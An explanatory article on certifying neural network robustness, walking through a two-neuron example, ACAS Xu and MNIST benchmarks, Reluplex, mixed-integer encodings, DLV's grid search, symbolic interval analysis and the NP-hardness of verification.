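# Certifying neural network robustness by exhaustive search, symbolic intervals, global optimisation and games

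## What is being proved when a network is certified robust?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set. Researchers most often try to prove robustness, which means roughly that a classifier that labels an image correctly gives the same label to every image close to it. A proof of this, for one image and one definition of "close", is a robustness certificate. The demand for such proofs comes from the discovery that networks with excellent test results can change their answer after alterations that a person would hardly notice. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a case in which changing a single pixel in a picture of a green traffic light leads a state-of-the-art network to label the light red.

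### The networks, and one small enough to check by hand

The networks being certified are feed-forward, meaning that numbers pass through a series of layers in a fixed order, with no loops. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually omits this function. Verification starts after training has fixed the weights and biases. A classifier has one output, or score, for each label, and its answer is normally the label with the highest score.

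Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], so they fill a square. The property to prove is that f is at most 2.5 everywhere on the square. This is true because the maximum of f there is 2. The diagonals divide the square into four quarters. In the right-hand quarter, both ReLUs receive positive numbers and the output is 2·x1. In the top and bottom quarters, only one of them does, and the output is x1 + |x2|. In the left-hand quarter, both return zero. None of these expressions exceeds 2 on the square, and f equals 2 everywhere on the edge x1 = 1.

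The argument works because there are only four cases, few enough to draw. Researchers call a ReLU unstable when its input can be both negative and positive over the set in question. Both ReLUs here are unstable, since x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each range from −2 to 2. Realistic networks have hundreds of unstable ReLUs or many more, which makes too many cases to draw, so each verification method has to establish f ≤ 2.5 without drawing them.

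### Distance, margin and query

An adversarial example is an input close to a correctly classified one that the network labels differently, although a person would give both the same label. Human judgement is hard to use in a proof, so in practice researchers replace it with a distance. Suppose someone changes three pixels of an image by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2. The L0 distance is the number of changed values, 3. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04, which is 0.3. The L-infinity distance is the size of the largest single change, 0.2.

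The perturbation set is the set of inputs for which the property must hold, usually all points within a chosen radius of one input. Under L-infinity it is a box, and the square above is the box of radius 1 around the origin. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that L-infinity and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) are common choices because they lead to linear constraints. This is convenient but has little to do with what people can see. A certificate for a small box gives no guarantee about a rotated photograph or one taken in the rain, because either may lie far outside the box.

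Any such problem is an instance of what Liu and colleagues call the verification problem: given an input set X and an output set Y, show that f(x) lies in Y whenever x lies in X. For robustness, X is the perturbation set and Y is the set of score vectors in which the correct label has the highest score. The classification margin at x is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. The network is robust on X exactly when the margin is positive at every point of X, so proving robustness means showing that the minimum margin over X is above zero. If we add a second output fixed at 2.5 to the two-neuron network and treat that output as the correct label, the smallest margin on the square is 0.5.

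Robustness requires a single label to score highest at every point of X. Huang and colleagues put this correctly in prose, but their displayed formula reverses the order of the quantifiers. It requires only that at every point some label scores at least as high as the rest, which is true of every network, robust or not.

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input set X and a property, here that every output lies in a set Y, and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Most verifiers search for a counterexample, an x in X whose output falls outside Y. The property holds if none exists.

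### Two kinds of test problem

Many papers test their methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), its developers had a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes that mapped sensor readings to manoeuvres. They worried about fitting it into certified avionics hardware, so they built a prototype that replaced it with 45 small networks taking up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in all, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks applies.

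One property from the Reluplex experiments covers an intruder that is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and flying towards the aircraft, with both speeds above stated minimums. It requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. The input set is again a box, but engineers chose its bounds for their meaning, with a different width for each input and no test example at the centre.

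A verdict is only as useful as the property being checked. Katz and colleagues also checked whether "clear of conflict" never comes out as the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. They found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but these turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. Even a proof of every property on their list would not show that two aircraft never collide, because the proofs cover only the advisories, not what happens when a pilot or autopilot follows them.

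Image classifiers are the other recurring test, and they have far more inputs. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest whose current benchmarks include colour images with 3,072 and 12,288 input values. One benchmark uses VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. For image classifiers, the property to be proved is almost always local robustness around particular test images. Researchers summarise the results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness at a stated radius. For instance, according to Huang and colleagues, Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST classifier with a provable error below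 5.8%, and so a certified accuracy above 94.2%, under any L-infinity change smaller than 0.1.

The number of inputs and the number of neurons are separate measures of a problem's size, and they affect different methods. A method that writes down constraints for every hidden neuron has more work to do as the number of neurons grows. For a method that explores the input space, the work grows with the number of inputs that may vary. Cutting each input's range into ten gives 100,000 boxes for ACAS Xu and 10 to the power 784 for MNIST. Huang and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete by either measure, so both kinds of method have a bad worst case. The VGG-16 benchmark separates the two measures by keeping the network fixed while some instances let a single pixel vary and others let all 150,528 values vary.

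### Why a failed search proves nothing

Testing a network on many inputs gives weak evidence of robustness but cannot prove it, because the perturbation set contains infinitely many points and any test covers finitely many. Certification work on ACAS Xu before the neural version had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues regard as insufficient for networks because they respond to a continuum of inputs. They make the same point about their own picture of a head-on encounter. It shows the advisories in tidy coloured regions, but it comes from a finite sample, so a wrong advisory could lie between the sampled points.

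The two-neuron network shows how easily this happens. If the property is changed to f ≤ 1.99, it becomes false, but the points that violate it form a thin strip along the right-hand edge, about 0.25% of the square. Someone who tests 100 random points has a 78% chance of missing the strip. Testing more points solves this problem for a network with two inputs, but not for one with 784.

Attack algorithms do better than random testing because they follow the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. They can still fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. An attack that starts in the left-hand quarter of the square, where f is zero throughout, has no direction in which to move because the gradient is also zero. Restarting from many points helps, but a failed attack still doesn't prove robustness. For one set of instances in the 2026 competition, built on small vision transformers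 (image networks of a more complicated design than those above), the proposers ran an attack of 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on each image. They discarded the images where it succeeded, along with those that could be settled by a proof that needed little computation. Ladner and colleagues record that the proposers claim only to have "mostly" removed instances with adversarial examples. A strong attack had failed on the remaining images, but the contestants still had to find out whether the networks were robust there.

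A single counterexample proves that a network is not robust, and anybody can confirm it by running the network once. A search that finds none proves robustness only if there is an argument that the search could not have missed one.

### What a verifier can guarantee

Liu and colleagues call a method sound if the property holds whenever the method returns "holds". Suppose the tightest bound a method can prove on the square is f ≤ 4, which is correct. For the property f ≤ 2.5 it must return "unknown", but it is still sound. A program that always returns "unknown" is also sound, so soundness alone is easy to achieve. The tester's method of checking 100 random points is unsound if he reports "holds" whenever none of them violates the property.

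Given enough time, a complete method always returns the correct answer, "holds" or "violated". On the same network, it returns "holds" for f ≤ 2.5 and for f ≤ 2, the tightest bound that is true. For f ≤ 1.99 it returns "violated", with a counterexample such as (1, 0). These definitions assume exact arithmetic, which verifiers running on ordinary hardware mostly don't use.

Researchers use "violated" in different ways. Liu and colleagues allow for incomplete solvers that return "violated" when an over-estimate of the possible outputs extends outside Y, even though the property may hold. The stricter convention, which seems better, requires an actual counterexample. The competition follows it when verifiers disagree, so a tool that claims a violation must provide the counterexample.

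Methods that compute numerical bounds can offer a guarantee between soundness and completeness. A method is complete up to an error if it can bring a lower and an upper bound within any chosen distance of each other, though the two need not meet. With an error of 0.1, such a method might place the maximum of f between 1.95 and 2.05, which proves f ≤ 2.5 and refutes f ≤ 1.9 but does not decide f ≤ 2. A smaller error will not help as long as the upper bound stays above 2. In practice, the maximum rarely equals the threshold exactly, so this guarantee is often closer to full completeness than it sounds.

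### The safe radius and the Lipschitz constant

Certification determines whether an input has a counterexample within a chosen radius. The maximum safe radius is the distance from the input to its nearest counterexample. If the property holds at the chosen radius, the maximum safe radius is at least that large. If a counterexample is found, the maximum safe radius is at most the distance to it. For the two-neuron network and the limit of 2.5, the safe radius around the origin is 1.25 in the L-infinity distance, because f first exceeds 2.5 when x1 exceeds 1.25. Without a formula, one can narrow down the safe radius by repeating the check at different radii. Katz and colleagues did this for five inputs to an ACAS Xu network and placed the radius of one of them between 0.025 and 0.05. Each result applies only to the input tested. They also tried to prove a global version, in which any two nearby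 inputs must give similar outputs, but succeeded only on small networks.

A Lipschitz constant lets a single evaluation of a network bound its output at infinitely many points. A number K is a Lipschitz constant of f if the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input, under a stated norm. For the two-neuron network under L-infinity, K = 2 is valid. The output at (0.5, 0) is 1, so at every point within 0.1 of that input the output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Any larger K is also valid but gives a wider, less useful interval. If K is too small, the output can fall outside the interval. Estimating K from samples, as the 2018 method CLEVER does, carries this risk, and Huang and colleagues, citing a critique by Goodfellow, conclude that the approach has a soundness problem.

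### Four families of methods

Huang and colleagues sort verification methods into constraint solving, search, global optimisation and over-approximation, but warn that these categories may overlap. They also sort the methods by the guarantee each provides: exact answers, one-sided bounds, converging bounds or statistical claims, which hold only with some probability. Four families from this classification approach the proof differently.

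Exhaustive search reduces the problem to finitely many cases and checks them all. Kwiatkowska's *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* describes an early method in which the cases are points of a grid laid over the neighbourhood and followed layer by layer. In Reluplex, which Huang and colleagues classify as constraint solving, the cases are the on-off states of the ReLUs.

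*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced symbolic interval analysis for neural networks. This form of over-approximation carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, written where possible as linear formulas in the inputs, and ends with a range that is guaranteed to contain the output. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines similar linear bounds with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases whenever the bounds are too loose to settle it.

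*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) uses a form of global optimisation in which a Lipschitz constant gives progressively tighter upper and lower bounds on both the smallest and the largest output.

Huang and colleagues count game-based methods as a kind of search. In these methods, one player chooses a feature of the image and a second player changes pixels within it. The methods explore the tree of possible moves to find lower and upper bounds on the maximum safe radius.

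## Can a verifier check every case?

Exhaustive search can reduce the infinitely many points of a perturbation set to finitely many cases in two ways. The first is to group the points by which ReLUs they turn on. There are finitely many groups, and together they contain every point. The second is to lay a grid over the set and test each grid point. This works with any kind of neuron, but it proves nothing about the points between grid points without a further argument.

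### One linear program per pattern

An activation pattern lists which ReLUs in a network are on (passing their input through unchanged) and which are off (outputting zero). The network is linear across inputs that share a pattern, because each ReLU applies the same linear function to all of them. These inputs form a region with flat sides, since each ReLU requires a linear expression to be at least zero if it is on, or at most zero if it is off. Finding the largest output in the region therefore means maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, even with thousands of variables.

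The two-neuron network has four patterns, one for each quarter of the square:

| ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | Output | Largest value on the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 | 2, where x1 = 1 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is 2, so f ≤ 2.5 holds. If a property is false, one of the linear programs returns a counterexample. The method is sound and complete because the four regions cover the whole square.

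A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n patterns, which is about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Most of these patterns can't occur. The network has five inputs and 50 ReLUs in each of its six hidden layers, and 50 flat cuts divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million pieces. Each later layer can cut every piece again in the same way, so at most about 10^38 patterns are possible. That is still far too many for a program to solve one at a time. Katz and colleagues report that earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

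### Why the worst case is bad for everyone

No known method avoids this growth on every network, because verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals (true-or-false variables or their negations). A solution assigns values to the variables so that every clause has at least one true literal. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check and that every other problem with easily checked solutions translates efficiently into it. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves all 3-SAT formulas in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

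Katz and colleagues showed how to write a formula as a ReLU network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 0 if all three literals are 0, and 1 otherwise. The ReLU keeps the value at exactly 1 when two or three literals are true. The output of the network is the sum of the clause values, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies them all.

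A network can represent the formula (X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3) by outputting the number of clauses that are satisfied. If X1 is true and the other variables are false, the last clause fails and the output is 2. If X2 is also true, the output is 3 and the formula is satisfied. A verifier that could quickly decide whether such a network can output the total number of clauses in its formula could quickly solve 3-SAT.

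There is a difficulty, which is that a network also accepts fractions. Set every input to 0.5. Every literal is then 0.5, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, and each clause has the value 1. Every formula would appear to have a solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions by requiring that

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

for a very small ε, which was supposed to hold only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, corrected and strengthened the proof, and they give a fuller account in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). They point out that the condition holds for every x between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5 the left-hand side is simply zero, so the original construction accepts every formula, solvable or not. Their replacement is to require that

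ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0,

which is true only at 0 and 1.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that a claimed counterexample is easy to check. Katz and colleagues proposed checking it by running the network, but they didn't rule out that the only counterexamples are numbers with impractically many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern as the evidence. Given the right pattern, a linear program finds a counterexample in polynomial time, and standard results guarantee that one of manageable length exists. Only choosing the pattern is hard, so if the number of ReLUs is capped, verification takes polynomial time however many inputs the network has.

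This evidence is available only for "violated". No known method gives a short proof of "holds" for every network, and most theorists doubt that such proofs always exist, because every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof of unsatisfiability. A certificate of robustness may therefore have to be longer than a counterexample.

One might hope that the hard cases need an elaborate network, but Sälzer and Lange showed that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough. For a formula with n variables they use

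g(x) = Σ [ReLU(½ − xi) + ReLU(xi − ½)] − Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the literals in clause j),

with every input between 0 and 1. The first sum runs over the variables. It is at most n/2, and equals n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The second sum runs over the clauses, and for such inputs it is zero only when all clauses are satisfied. So g reaches n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. This is much the same question as whether f exceeds 2.5 on the square. The problem also stays hard when all weights and biases come from a set of just three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

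Later papers vary the construction. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), a literal and its negation both have the value zero when the input is 0.5, so a fractional input can never satisfy more clauses than some true-or-false assignment does. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes the whole assignment as one number, using the base-4 digit 1 for true and 3 for false. A network only three neurons wide extracts the digits one at a time, so a single input is enough to encode an entire logic problem if the network is deep enough.

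The translation is useful for generating test problems. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes 96 of them, built with a condition that needs only one ReLU per variable, x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0. Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark of this kind, called SAT ReLU, in the 2026 competition. Its correct answers are known beforehand from the formulas, unlike those of most competition benchmarks.

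NP-completeness describes the worst networks anyone could construct. Networks trained on aircraft encounters or handwritten digits seldom resemble hard logic puzzles, so a solver may need to examine only a small fraction of the patterns.

### Reluplex splits as late as possible

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable, chosen so that all the equations hold, and repeatedly adjusts variables that lie outside their permitted bounds. Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allow the output to differ from max(0, input). Reluplex fixes a mismatch by changing one of the two variables so that the ReLU holds again. This may push another variable out of bounds, which Reluplex then repairs. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing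 the same ReLU five times.

Suppose we look for a violation of f ≤ 1.99. Let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 be the inputs of the two ReLUs, a1 and a2 their outputs, and y = a1 + a2. All variables start at zero, and y must be at least 1.99. One possible run first raises y and a1 to 1.99. Now a1 doesn't match z1, so z1 also rises to 1.99, for instance with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.99. That makes z2 equal to 0.01, so a2 becomes 0.01 and y becomes 2. All the constraints now hold, so (1, 0.99) is a counterexample, found without fixing in advance which ReLUs were on.

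To prove f ≤ 2.5, the solver has to show that y ≥ 2.5 is impossible, which it can do here by tightening bounds. Since z1 and z2 are at most 2, so are a1 and a2. For a1 and a2 to add up to at least 2.5, each must be at least 0.5, so both ReLUs must be on. But then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, so the solver reaches a contradiction without any splits. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to fix all the others. When a contradiction follows from an earlier split, Reluplex can also undo all later splits at once.

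The first test of Reluplex compared it with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, each of which had a solution, with a four-hour limit. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second and timed out on the other five. Its logs showed that it failed whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds.

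Real properties took much longer. The head-on property described earlier, which forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and dead ahead, held on all 42 networks tested. The proofs took an average of about 11 minutes and 1,240 splits per network. Another property caps the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, averaging 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits each, and timed out on four more. Both average split counts are tiny compared with 10^38. One query found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations.

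The time also depends heavily on the size of the perturbation set. For one input, Reluplex proved robustness at radius 0.01 in six seconds but needed four hours at radius 0.1. A larger set presumably leaves more ReLUs unstable. ReluVal, which Wang and colleagues built on symbolic intervals, later proved ACAS Xu properties much faster than Reluplex.

### On and off as whole numbers

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, leave the choice between on and off to an optimiser. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets one such variable, d, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. For a neuron with input z between −2 and 2 and output a, as in the two-neuron network, the constraints are:

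- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ 2d
- a ≤ z + 2(1 − d)
- d is 0 or 1

If d = 0, then a must be 0, and a ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. If d = 1, the fourth constraint becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z gives a = z. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. For a general input range from l to u, the upper limits on a become u·d and z − l(1 − d).

The optimiser first lets each d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The program's maximum can be higher than the true maximum but not lower. For the two-neuron network it is 3, reached for example at (1, 0) with d = 0.75 and an output of 1.5 for both neurons, where the true outputs are 1. Since 3 is above 2.5, the optimiser has to fix one of the variables. If it turns ReLU(x1 + x2) off, the bound falls to 2 and that branch is finished without fixing the other neuron. If it turns the same ReLU on, the bound stays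 at 3, so it must fix the other neuron too, after which the bound is 2 either way. This method, called branch and bound, deals with three cases here instead of the four in full enumeration. On larger networks, a single good bound can remove an enormous number of patterns.

Katz and colleagues had concluded from their trials that mixed-integer encodings also suffer from the explosion of cases. Tjeng and colleagues got much further, largely by computing tighter bounds l and u before the main search. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is stable and needs no d. Their verifier computes rough bounds first and spends time on better ones only where these might help. On one MNIST network it took 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed the bounds over all possible images, rather than just those in the perturbation set, the time rose to 58 seconds per image, not counting an initial hour spent computing the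 bounds. When they replaced l and u with a symmetric range, as some earlier encodings did, the time rose to more than an hour.

Their measurements suggest that the total number of ReLUs matters much less than the number of unstable ones. All the networks below classify MNIST digits, with a radius of 0.1:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, average | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
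| Same design, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, trained for a different kind of proof | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The network with 500 ReLUs is the slowest of the four to verify. Its unstable ReLUs don't fully explain this. The verifier also could not rule out any of the wrong labels in advance, whereas it ruled out six or seven of the nine for the first network.

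The first network in the table is a classifier trained with Wong and Kolter's method. The best earlier proof had shown that its error under attack was at most 5.82%. A strong gradient attack had found errors on 4.11% of the test images, including those the network misclassified without any attack. Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each image could be misclassified under attack and found that the exact error is 4.38%. Most of the gap between the two earlier figures therefore came from the looseness of the proof, but the attack had also missed 27 of the 10,000 images.

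They also report finding the nearest adversarial example two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, though the ratio is rough because the Reluplex times come from another group's paper. Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small colour photographs, and the verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. That is a large network for a complete method, but it mislabelled 73% of the unperturbed test images, and its certified accuracy was about 22%. The result shows that a large network can be easy to verify if training has made most of its ReLUs stable, but not that accurate networks of that size can be verified. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, still uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks.

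### A grid, refined layer by layer

Both Reluplex and the mixed-integer encoding rely on ReLUs being piecewise linear. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016, presented at CAV 2017) instead uses a grid to make the number of cases finite. Kwiatkowska describes the approach, implemented in a tool called DLV (Deep Learning Verification), as the first practical automated method for verifying the robustness of individual decisions.

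A grid with a spacing of 0.5 has 25 points on the square of the two-neuron network. The largest value of f at any of them is 2, so none violates f ≤ 2.5. For this network the check happens to be a proof, since f is convex and so takes its largest value on each small square at a corner. But now add three neurons:

30·ReLU(x1 − 0.15) − 60·ReLU(x1 − 0.25) + 30·ReLU(x1 − 0.35)

This is zero except when x1 lies between 0.15 and 0.35, and it rises to 3 at x1 = 0.25. The new network matches the old one at all 25 grid points, but its output at (0.25, 0) is 3.5.

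DLV's theory addresses this problem by assuming that its steps, called manipulations, are minimal. A manipulation moves from one point to another, for example by increasing x1 by 0.5. It is minimal if it can't be divided into smaller steps that pass through a point whose label differs from the labels at both ends. With the three extra neurons, the step from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) isn't minimal, because the property holds at both ends and fails halfway. Huang and colleagues prove that the whole region is safe if the search finds no change of label, provided that all steps are minimal, the search tries every permitted step from every point it reaches, and the boxes spanned by the steps cover the region. Without minimal steps, the search shows only that the points it visited are safe.

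The natural smallest step for a digital image is one grey level, because pixels take whole values from 0 to 255. Steps of this size can reach every image that a file can store. But if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit can go up by one, down by one or stay the same, there are 3^784 images to test, or about 10^374. The paper calls such a search impractical.

DLV therefore works on selected neurons and moves through the network one layer at a time. In the starting layer, it picks the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average and allows each a range around its value for the original image. These ranges form a box, called the region. DLV then tries combinations of steps within the region and checks the label after each one. If the label changes, DLV looks for an input image that would produce those neuron values, and discards the finding if there is none. If the label never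 changes, it moves to the next layer. The region there must cover the previous region when mapped back. The new steps must also refine the old ones, which means that each old step can be reproduced by a sequence of new steps. Under these conditions, safety in the deeper layer implies safety in the shallower one.

The refinement can find a change of label that a coarser search misses. In a small experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. They tested the centre and eight edge points of a square extending one unit in each direction from the input (3.59, 1.11). All nine points had the same label, even though the curve crossed the square. When DLV repeated the search in the first hidden layer, with finer steps for two of the neurons, it found a point with the other label.

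On image networks DLV made several compromises. Exact refinement led to steps so small that the search became unaffordable, so it accepts refinement up to a chosen precision. To cut the number of combinations, it divides the selected neurons into groups, called features, and treats them as independent. This could miss a label change that needs two features to move together. Huang and colleagues also say that they can't confirm in theory that the steps are minimal. They ran the original experiments on a laptop:

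| Data | Parameters | Neurons DLV could change | Time to find an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 600,810 | up to 150 of 21,632 in the first layer | up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10, small colour images | 1,250,858 | up to 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
| German traffic signs | not stated | not stated | seconds to about 20 minutes |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138,357,544 | up to 20,000 | not stated |

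In one traffic-sign run, DLV took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30. In another, it took only seconds to make the network classify a limit of 80 as a limit of 30, with 99% confidence.

DLV also returned some verdicts of "safe". It did so for MNIST images when it could change up to 40 neurons in the first layer. For one photograph of a street sign, it found no change of label when it could change 20,000 of the 3.2 million neurons in VGG-16's second layer. These verdicts cover less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, moved in steps of a fixed size, so they are much weaker than a proof for every image within some distance. Huang and colleagues could work with a network of 138 million parameters in 2016 because they checked so little of it. Tjeng and colleagues, whose method is complete, list discretisation among the incomplete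 methods.

Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, objected that a "safe" verdict from DLV depends on the assumption that the finite set of points it checks represents the infinite one, while Reluplex can guarantee that no counterexample lies between those points. Huang and colleagues, who developed DLV, replied that Reluplex handles only ReLU networks and encodes the entire network at once. It had handled 300 ReLUs, whereas their MNIST network had 630,016. They also doubted that covering a continuous space had much benefit. This doubt is reasonable for images, because image files store only whole grey levels. But DLV mostly searched hidden layers, using steps chosen by a heuristic, and the objection from Katz and colleagues still applies there.

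DLV was also slow at finding counterexamples. *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, a set of slides for a later talk by Huang, compares tools that try to change as few pixels as possible. DLV needed an average of 181 seconds per MNIST image and changed 13 pixels, while an attack by Carlini and Wagner needed 17 seconds and changed 7. Later work by Huang, Kwiatkowska and others replaced the assumption of minimal steps with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the scores can change between neighbouring grid points.

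## How does symbolic interval analysis bound a network's output?

Mixed-integer verifiers bound the hidden neurons before their main search begins. Interval methods extend this step to the whole network, computing a range for each neuron in turn, including the output. If the upper end of the output's range is below the limit in the property, the verifier has proved the property without examining any activation pattern. Otherwise it returns "unknown".

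### Plain intervals and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of numbers. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and the difference is [a − d, b − c]. A weight multiplies both ends of a range, and a negative weight also swaps them. ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. A ReLU network uses no other operations, so computing its output range takes little more work than running the network twice.

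Symbolic interval analysis is sound, meaning that the output range it computes for an input box contains the network's output at every point of the box. Wang and colleagues, who built ReluVal, derive this from two facts. If the input is a single point, treated as a range of width zero, interval arithmetic gives exactly the network's output. And if one input range contains another, the output range computed from the first contains the one computed from the second.

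The computed interval may also contain many values that the network never outputs. In the two-neuron network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), both ReLU inputs range over [−2, 2] on the square [−1, 1]² and both ReLU outputs over [0, 2], so interval arithmetic puts f in [0, 4]. The true maximum is 2. An output of 4 would require x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 to both equal 2 at the same point, but the first equals 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the same inputs. Researchers call this the dependency problem, and it affects even simple expressions such as 2x − x. For x between 0 and 1, the true range is [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2].

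Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy collision-avoidance network. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. Both hidden values are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. Plain interval arithmetic then gives:

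- 2x + 3y lies in [11, 27]
- x + y lies in [5, 11]
- the output lies in [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22]

An output of 0 would require x = 4 and y = 1 at the first neuron but x = 6 and y = 5 at the second.

### Carrying formulas through the network

Symbolic interval analysis keeps 2x + 3y and x + y as formulas and subtracts the second from the first to get x + 2y. It inserts the ranges of x and y only after this subtraction, which gives the exact range, [6, 16]. If the steering angle had to stay below 20, this method could prove that it does, which plain intervals could not.

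In general each neuron has a lower and an upper formula, both linear in the network's inputs. In the first layer the two are identical. To get the upper formula of a neuron in a later layer, one multiplies the upper formulas of the previous layer by the positive weights and the lower formulas by the negative weights, and adds the results together with the bias. The lower formula swaps the two roles. At each ReLU, ReluVal then applies the following rule:

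- If the upper formula is never positive on the input set, the ReLU is always off, and both formulas become 0.
- If the lower formula is never negative, the ReLU is always on, and both formulas pass through unchanged.
- Otherwise ReluVal treats the ReLU as unstable. The lower formula becomes 0. The upper formula survives only if it is itself always positive; if not, ReluVal replaces it with a number, its maximum.

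The method loses information in the last case. One version of the ReluVal paper gives an example, a variant of the steering network in which the second hidden neuron computes x − y, which ranges from −1 to 5. The output is 2x + 3y − ReLU(x − y), and its true range is [8, 26]. Under the rule above, the range [0, 5] replaces ReLU(x − y), so the output formulas become 2x + 3y − 5 and 2x + 3y. Together they span [6, 27], the same range that plain interval arithmetic gives. The lower bound falls to 6 because the replacement allows the neuron to output 5 at x = 4 and y = 1, where 2x + 3y is 11. The neuron actually outputs 5 only at x = 6 and y = 1, where 2x + 3y is 15.

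For this variant the paper gives a tighter range, [8, 27], by using x − y as the upper bound on ReLU(x − y). This is a mistake, because at x = 4 and y = 5 the formula gives −1 while the ReLU outputs 0. The final range happens to be correct, but the same reasoning could produce a false proof on another network. The general algorithm later in the paper avoids the error by replacing the formula with its maximum.

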